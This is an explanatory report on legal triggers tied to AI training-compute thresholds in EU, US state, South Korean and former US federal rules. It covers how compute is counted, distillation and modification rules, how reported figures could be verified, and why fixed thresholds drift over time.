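# Legal triggers tied to revisable technical metrics: compute thresholds, evaluation results and the power to change them

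## What a revisable trigger is and which AI laws contain one

Several laws on artificial intelligence place duties on a developer once a technical measurement of its model passes a set number. The best-known example is Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The article creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a set of safety obligations follows. Hardware and training methods keep changing, so this number may pick out the wrong models within a few years, and Article 51 directs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend it when necessary. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25.

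A legal trigger is a rule that puts a duty or power into effect once a stated condition holds. The trigger is revisable if the law provides a way to change that condition as the technology develops.

Article 51 has all the parts that such a trigger needs. Its purpose is to control "systemic risk". The Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, covers risks specific to highly capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such risk can't be measured directly, so the drafters chose the amount of computation used in training as an indicator. The counting rule is that the total is "cumulative", so it includes more than the main training run. The threshold is 10^25. The legal consequence is a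 classification that brings duties, and the Commission holds the power to revise.

These parts can fail separately. A well-chosen threshold does little good if the counting rule leaves out the stage of development that used most of the computation. Careful counting also does not help if the indicator no longer tracks danger.

### Why legislators count operations

Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs fit the training data. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, and each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. A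 chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips running nonstop at full speed would need under twelve days, and nearly four months to reach 10^26, the number in the American laws.

Legislators could write the danger itself into law, with a rule that covers any model able to give expert help with a biological weapon. But a developer would not know whether the rule applied until someone had built and tested the model, and by then it might already be in use. An evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can or tends to do, comes closer to measuring the danger than an operation count does, but it also requires a model to test. Evaluations range from general benchmarks, such as a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to tests for particular hazardous skills.

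Legislators use training compute as a measurable proxy for what they want to control. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* lists its advantages. Training any model requires compute, and the amount is a simple number that a developer can estimate before training and others can verify afterwards. Large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes universities and small companies. The yearly review of definitions in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has similar aims, which are early, simple and externally verifiable determination.

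Compute can serve as a proxy for danger because of what researchers call scaling laws. As developers add compute, along with data and parameters, a model's prediction error on unseen data falls fairly smoothly and predictably. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring. On either view, compute is a reasonable guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to whether it has any particular dangerous skill.

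A compute trigger will therefore cover some models that the law's purpose does not reach (over-inclusion) and miss some that it does (under-inclusion). *The Role of Compute Thresholds* accepts both errors and recommends using the threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it.

### From 10^25 to a Commission decision

Under Article 51(1), a model can be classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in two ways. The first is that it has high impact capabilities, assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. This standard is open-ended and contains no number. The second is that the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, designates the model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

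Article 51(2) adds a numerical threshold to the open standard. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high impact capabilities, and no one has to run a benchmark first.

Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. In practice, this can require notification before training ends, because a company that has reserved the chips for a run of that size already knows the model will meet the condition. The notification must include the information that shows the condition is met. If the company does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model some other way, the Commission may designate it.

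Under Article 52(2), the company may attach an argument that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. A company might argue that it spent most of the operations on an experimental design that turned out weak. The rule is therefore a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party shows otherwise. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

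A company whose model is above the 10^25 threshold has to persuade the Commission not to cover it, while the Commission has to make the case for covering a model below it. An error in the threshold puts the burden of argument on the wrong side. This is a real drawback, but either side can still correct the result for a single model without anyone amending the law.

### Five laws compared

Three American states and South Korea use the same indicator with a threshold ten times higher. California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required compute costs above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026),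 dropped the cost condition and adopted California's definition. The governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, repeats the definition almost word for word.

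South Korea's AI Basic Act is harder to classify. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and leaves the compute number to an enforcement decree. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft that covers systems with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria in a public notice. The US International Trade Administration lists compute above 10^26 alongside state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the version the President signed on 21 January 2026 omitted the draft's operative provisions and covered only matters such as start dates and repeals.

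That account is probably mistaken. It may describe only the decree's supplementary articles, which usually contain start dates and repeals. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) also summarises a later proposal to amend the decree, which builds on numbered substantive articles. Still, the Korean row below relies on these secondary accounts, so it is less certain than the other four rows, which follow the statutes.

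| Law | Indicator | Threshold | Revenue condition | Duty triggered | Who may change the threshold, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute, as a presumption of high impact capabilities | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risk; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | The Commission, by delegated act |
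| California SB 53 | Training compute of a foundation model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Above $500 million a year, with affiliates, for the heavier duties | All frontier developers: transparency report; incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: publish and follow a safety framework; send summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state | The legislature, by statute; the Department of Technology recommends changes yearly |
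| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | The legislature, by statute; an office in the Department of Financial Services may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | The legislature, by statute; the state emergency management agency may recommend changes in yearly reports, the first due by 1 January 2029 |
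| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | Cumulative training compute, together with further criteria | 10^26 FLOP ("at least" or "more than", depending on the account) | None reported for this duty | Identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's life cycle; monitor and respond to incidents | The government, by amending the decree |

The laws differ more in who can change the threshold, shown in the last column, than in the numbers themselves. A legislature delegates part of its power when it lets another body make or change binding rules. The EU did this in Article 51, which lets the Commission change the threshold through delegated acts, measures that supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. South Korea did it by leaving the number to a decree. In the three American states, agencies study the definitions and send recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new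 statute before anything changes. New York's implementing office also has a general power to make rules, but the section that grants it does not mention the threshold. By a strict standard, only the EU and South Korean laws contain a trigger that someone other than the legislature can revise.

The compute threshold also works differently in each system. California, New York and Illinois define a foundation model (a broadly trained, general and adaptable model) as a "frontier model" if and only if it exceeds 10^26 operations, and a developer cannot contest the classification. Their definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much compute, so it can apply well before a model exists. In the EU, a developer can rebut the classification of a model above the threshold, and a model below it can still be designated. In South Korea, if the draft's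 wording survived, a model must exceed 10^26 operations and also meet further criteria. An outdated threshold therefore does the most harm in the American statutes, because nobody can correct the result for an individual model.

All three American state laws require every frontier developer to publish basic information and report critical incidents, but the sections on civil penalties for those failures apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose group took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that sells little could train the most powerful model in the world and face no civil penalty under those sections for a missing report. California at least includes the revenue threshold in its yearly review.

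### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure entered American law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. It provided for developers to report to the federal government on their plans for training powerful models, their safety measures and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses). The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

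The lower threshold addressed a known gap in coverage, since specialised scientific models need far less compute than general ones. MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, generated tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours after researchers reversed its objective. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, used very little compute compared with the leading language models. A single threshold of 10^26 would have missed both. The order's numbers were also interim, and the Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule on 11 September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148.

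The general threshold remained in use after the order ended. California legislators had already put it into SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and it appeared again in SB 53 and the statutes that copied SB 53. Neither the EU's Article 51 nor any of the three state laws contains a counterpart to the order's biological threshold.

### Reporting, safety duties and prohibition

A threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten does very different damage depending on what hangs on it.

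The lightest consequence is a duty to report. Executive Order 14110 imposed one, and so does the part of SB 53 that applies to every frontier developer, which requires a transparency report including the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A developer that falls under such a rule by mistake loses some staff time, and the government gets information it can use to judge whether the threshold is set at the right level, so a rough proxy is good enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on similar grounds, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

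Safety duties cost more and continue for as long as the model is in use. The EU requires evaluations, risk mitigation and cybersecurity. The state laws require a large developer to write a safety framework and comply with it. Penalties reach $1 million in California and, for repeat violations, $3 million in New York and Illinois. When a threshold covers too many models, these duties change how a company builds and releases its product, and the company can fairly ask for a better reason than an operation count. The EU addresses this through the rebuttal procedure, while the states leave much of the duties' content to the developer, whose framework must define its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

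Prohibition or suspension needs the strongest justification, because a mistaken ban keeps a harmless and perhaps useful model from ever appearing. None of the five laws forbids a model merely because of its compute, but some proposals would. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, that would require developers of high-compute models to get a permit before training or deployment. Other proposals would ban training above a compute ceiling, with exceptions for a multinational safety consortium or for training runs with strong evidence of safety. Lowering such a ceiling can stop a project that was previously lawful, a more serious effect than the paperwork created by lowering a reporting threshold.

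The New York and Illinois laws are prohibitions in form but work like reporting duties. Both forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. To comply, a company must name its owners, addresses and contacts and pay a share of the administrative costs. The specific penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day plus any assessment owed. Neither statute states a ground on which the agency could refuse a filing. For now, the burden is that of a reporting duty, and the justification can be correspondingly modest. If a later amendment gave the agency discretion to refuse, the same provision would become a licensing requirement, and a large company would need permission to train a model above the 10^26 threshold.

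## How training compute is counted for legal purposes

Whether a model exceeds a threshold of 10^25 operations depends on which operations count. Suppose a company uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one. The smaller model may fall well below the threshold if only its own training counts, but well above it if the larger model's training counts too. Whoever writes the counting rule can therefore change which models a law covers without changing the threshold.

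### Two standard estimates

Developers usually estimate their training compute, either from the size of the model and its data or from the hardware they used. For most language models, the estimate from size is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which makes six per parameter for each token.

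Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR gets the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. With all 671 billion, it gives about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The active parameters are the right choice because the others are not used to process that token, but whether the model exceeds the threshold still depends on which parameters the legal rule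 counts.

The hardware estimate is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their peak rate in operations per second and U is the share of that rate they actually achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example, a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission gets about 6.5 × 10^23. Utilisation is the softest input here. If the chips really achieved 35%, the count would be 30% lower.

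### What the Commission counts

Under the AI Act's preamble, cumulative compute includes the operations used to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds on the weights (the parameter values) of an earlier model, it should add the compute that produced them.

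The Commission also lists examples of compute that developers may leave out. These include compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, so testing a model does not bring it closer to the threshold. Developers may also exclude compute used for experiments that only teach the staff something, publicly accessible synthetic data, and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

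A developer may use any method of estimation if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. The margin is wide because many estimates are made before training ends. It also makes the threshold less exact, since a developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25.

The guidelines also contain a second, lower threshold. The AI Act places basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, on providers of all general-purpose models, but its articles give no compute figure for that category. The Commission's indicative criterion covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the category if transcription is all it does well. The Stack's *Not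 sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model training, had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might be.

Developers also count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, they include only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they add the rest of the training compute, including compute used to generate private synthetic data.

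### Modifying someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and for DeepSeek-V3 about 1.1 × 10^24. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is classified the same way, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

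The Commission chose a relative measure because the same change, made with the same amount of data, takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit to the many developers who build on existing models. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that modest further development of a highly capable model can substantially change its capabilities.

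The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds another 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission. If an unrelated company downloads the model and does the same additional training, it has used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the indicative criterion. The original developer's count stays at 9 × 10^24. The resulting model could be identical in both cases, but in the second the Commission would have to notice it and intervene.

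California's SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law has no equivalent of the one-third rule. On a literal reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's 2 × 10^26 model has produced a frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. It is less clear whether that company has "trained" the model and so become a frontier developer.

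The earlier California bill, SB 1047, addressed this directly with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A state agency, the Frontier Model Division, was to set the figure from 2027. New York's amended RAISE Act copies SB 53's definition and is just as unclear.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which lets a developer reproduce much of what the teacher can do with a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but they count the compute used to generate its outputs if the data stay private.

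Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generates two trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this uses 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on that text adds 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 26 times higher.

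One reason to leave the teacher's compute out of a student model's count is that developers who buy access to another company's model usually can't know how much compute went into it. Another is that a student can be much weaker than its teacher, in which case counting the teacher's compute would bring a fairly harmless model under duties meant for the most capable ones. But if the teacher's compute is left out, a company could train a very large model, keep it in-house and sell only a student whose official count is low. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole and think that accounting standards which leave it open may be of very limited use. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the compute for training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as one of its teachers.

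Lawyers do not agree on what the EU rule is. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines to mean that a distilled model takes on the compute of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion in the annex. This reading has some basis, however, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If a distilled model is only a version of the original, it shares the original's classification and needs no compute count of its own. The guidelines contain no test for deciding when a distilled model is a separate model.

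California's definition has no rule on distillation. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed that category.

### Who can check the figure

For now, the developer supplies the compute figure. A company that notifies the Commission must report its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also ask for technical documentation, including the computational resources used. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A few days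 earlier, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

One possible check is to run both formulas and compare the results. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, discusses this along with whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing clusters. For DeepSeek-V3, for example, DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the chips' 16-bit peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second, that allows at most about 10^25 operations. The size formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, which implies that the chips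 ran at about a third of their peak rate, a plausible level. A figure of 3% or 120% would have been a warning sign. But DeepSeek supplied the inputs to both formulas, so the comparison can only show that its reported figures are consistent with each other.

Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that an auditor could follow, with a calculation for each activity and a justification for each estimate or exemption. The Commission asks only for a total and a description of the method. Itemised reports would let an official see, for example, that a developer had left out a teacher model. But they would also add paperwork and give the government sensitive information, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor would still need evidence from outside the company.

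*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) looked to hardware for evidence of training compute. It found that the EU, the United States under Executive Order 14110 and the UK had all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. The most useful records available today are cloud companies' billing and usage data. These show the number and type of chips and the hours they ran, which covers every input to the hardware formula except utilisation. They don't help when a developer uses its own data centre, and when a run is split between several cloud companies, each company's records cover only part of it.

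Ansari's other options are weaker or further off. Software can recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against a developer who tries to disguise the work. Electricity use reveals a large computing job but cannot distinguish AI training from other large jobs, such as climate simulations. A tamper-resistant counter on the chip itself would be the most direct solution. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Even a perfect counter would record only how many operations a chip performed, so someone would still have to decide which operations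 belonged to which model.

### Changing the count instead of the number

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines still carry a lot of weight in practice, because the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models and has announced that it will enforce them according to its own reading of the Act.

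The Commission must adopt a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold, and the European Parliament or the Council can block that act. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines without the consent of either. Before issuing them in July 2025, it held a month-long public consultation and presented a version to the member states, but neither step gave anyone a veto. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the April draft, differs from the final text on several points that affect who is covered.

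| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Line for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Permitted error | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |
| Parameters in the short formula | Those active in each pass | All of them, but only for some dense models, which use every parameter on every token |
| Training compute of a teacher model | No exclusion | Excluded |
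| Point at which a modifier becomes a provider | A third of a fixed threshold | A third of the original model's compute |

The draft never took effect, so these changes did not alter anyone's duties. But the draft and the final text interpret the same statute and its 10^25 threshold. Casper and colleagues read the draft as counting teacher models and supported that approach, but three months later the final text excluded teacher models. For a developer that relies on distillation, this exclusion could matter more than a tenfold change in the threshold.

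The guidelines have not changed since then. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the July 2025 version on 1 May 2026. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

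There is a good case for keeping the counting rule easy to change. The Commission argues that a precise and exhaustive list of what to count isn't feasible. If developers discover a technique that the rule misses, the Commission can update the rule in a few months. A clear published interpretation is also more useful to companies than a vague statute. The 2025 consultation seems to have improved the text. The Commission moved the lower threshold to 10^23 after concluding that the smaller models among its examples came from academic and other non-commercial research groups and were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. California put its counting rule in the statute, so correcting it takes a new law, and until then developers have to work out for themselves what a "material modification" is.

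The Commission could use the guidelines to make a change that Parliament or the Council would have resisted as a delegated act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold and that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission could give developers some of the same relief through the guidelines by letting them exclude more compute from the total. The Act's preamble limits these exclusions because it counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Beyond that, the main safeguard is the Court. A company that a broader count brings under the Act has good reason to challenge it, but companies that benefit from a narrower count will not sue, so that change may never come before a judge.

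## Why a fixed compute threshold stops catching what it was meant to catch

A threshold of 10^25 operations would pick out different models in 2029 than it did in 2024, even if every developer counted its training compute honestly and by the same rule. This change over time is drift. Developers keep making their training runs larger, so more models exceed the threshold each year. They also keep finding more efficient methods, so a model with a given ability needs less compute each year and can end up below the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover some models it was not meant to catch while missing others that it was.

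### More models above the threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, if a threshold equals the largest training run today, the largest run will be ten times the threshold in about 20 months. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when Executive Order 14110 introduced that threshold in October 2023. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

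Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute that AI work would use. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and spending suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight and arrived at 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that the share of this compute used for training would be 40% for models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users.

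The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of that year's training compute, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for two models the size of Gemini Ultra, or for 24 models a tenth as large. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the share of each year's compute that goes into the largest run, which was 46% in 2020 (GPT-3) but only 15% in 2022.

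| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 (Epoch AI's estimates) | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These numbers are not a count of the models that any law will cover. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which lowers the medians by leaving out many lesser-known ones. They also included models that companies may never offer in the EU, which could have the opposite effect.

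Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A constant growth rate between those figures would put the count at the end of 2028 between 56 and 106, depending on whether "by" means the start or the end of the year. Kumar and Manning's median of 81 is in the middle of that range. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

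Much of the expected increase in covered models comes from keeping the threshold fixed. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no upward trend.

### Less compute for the same ability

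The effect of better algorithms has a simple approximate formula:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

C0 is the compute that a capability needs at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^25 FLOP today. If g is 3, the same capability will need about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in three years. If g is 6, it will need about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

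Nobody knows g precisely. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, the requirement in the example would fall to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow end of the range and 6.8 × 10^22 at the fast end, a 25-fold difference. Their data ended in 2023, and they measured performance by how well models predict text, so g could be quite different for a particular dangerous skill.

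Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. At the 5-fold estimate, a developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run could add 1% and get a model as capable as one trained with 4.5 × 10^25. Its official count would rise to only about 9.1 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold. Developers have probably moved a larger share of their compute into post-training since 2024, so the count may now reflect more of this work.

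In autumn 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and a base model is one that has been through only the main training run. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, differed little. The blogger Zvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The evidence is not firm, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. If Zvi is right, anyone who judged these models by their main training runs would have missed most of the progress in that period.

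### Raising or lowering the number

Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on why the law has one. A threshold meant to cover every model that reaches a fixed level of danger has to fall as training such models takes less compute. One meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP in both cases and assumes the largest runs grow fourfold a year.

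| Years passed | To track a fixed capability, g = 3 | To track a fixed capability, g = 6 | To track the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After three years, the right threshold for catching the leading models is about 1,700 times the right threshold for catching a fixed capability, even assuming the slower rate of algorithmic progress. A body with the power to revise the threshold can't revise it well until someone tells it which of these two purposes to follow.

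The EU's AI Act leans towards targeting the leading models. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, and a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than those. This supports raising the threshold over time. The Act also requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency when it amends the threshold, so that it reflects the state of the art. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, but if every developer adopts them, the same companies stay in the lead.

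But the Act's purpose is to control systemic risk, and a model that creates such a risk does not become safe because a competitor releases a better one. The Commission could therefore defend either raising or lowering the threshold, although the definition gives it a stronger case for raising it.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a fixed level of harm, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) summarises as at least 50 deaths, an incident with chemical or biological weapons, or theft or damage worth over $1 billion. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029. If training such a model takes less compute by then, California should lower its threshold. Under the law's yearly review, however, the Department of Technology is meant to keep the definition of a frontier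 model focused on models at the frontier of development, which would mean raising the threshold.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a separate purpose of SB 53, which is to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. For that purpose, missing a model that would have revealed a new danger is worse than covering some harmless models, whose developers lose only some time and money. This favours a low threshold, at least for the reporting duties.

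The danger posed by a fixed capability can also change. Heim and Koessler note that risk depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks. For example, a model that finds flaws in common software becomes less dangerous once companies have repaired those flaws. Heim and Koessler would also raise a threshold if research showed that the models above it posed little risk, or if falling costs brought in so many small developers that oversight became too burdensome. So a legislature would need more than an estimate of g to set a threshold, even if it cared only about danger.

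### Compute used after training

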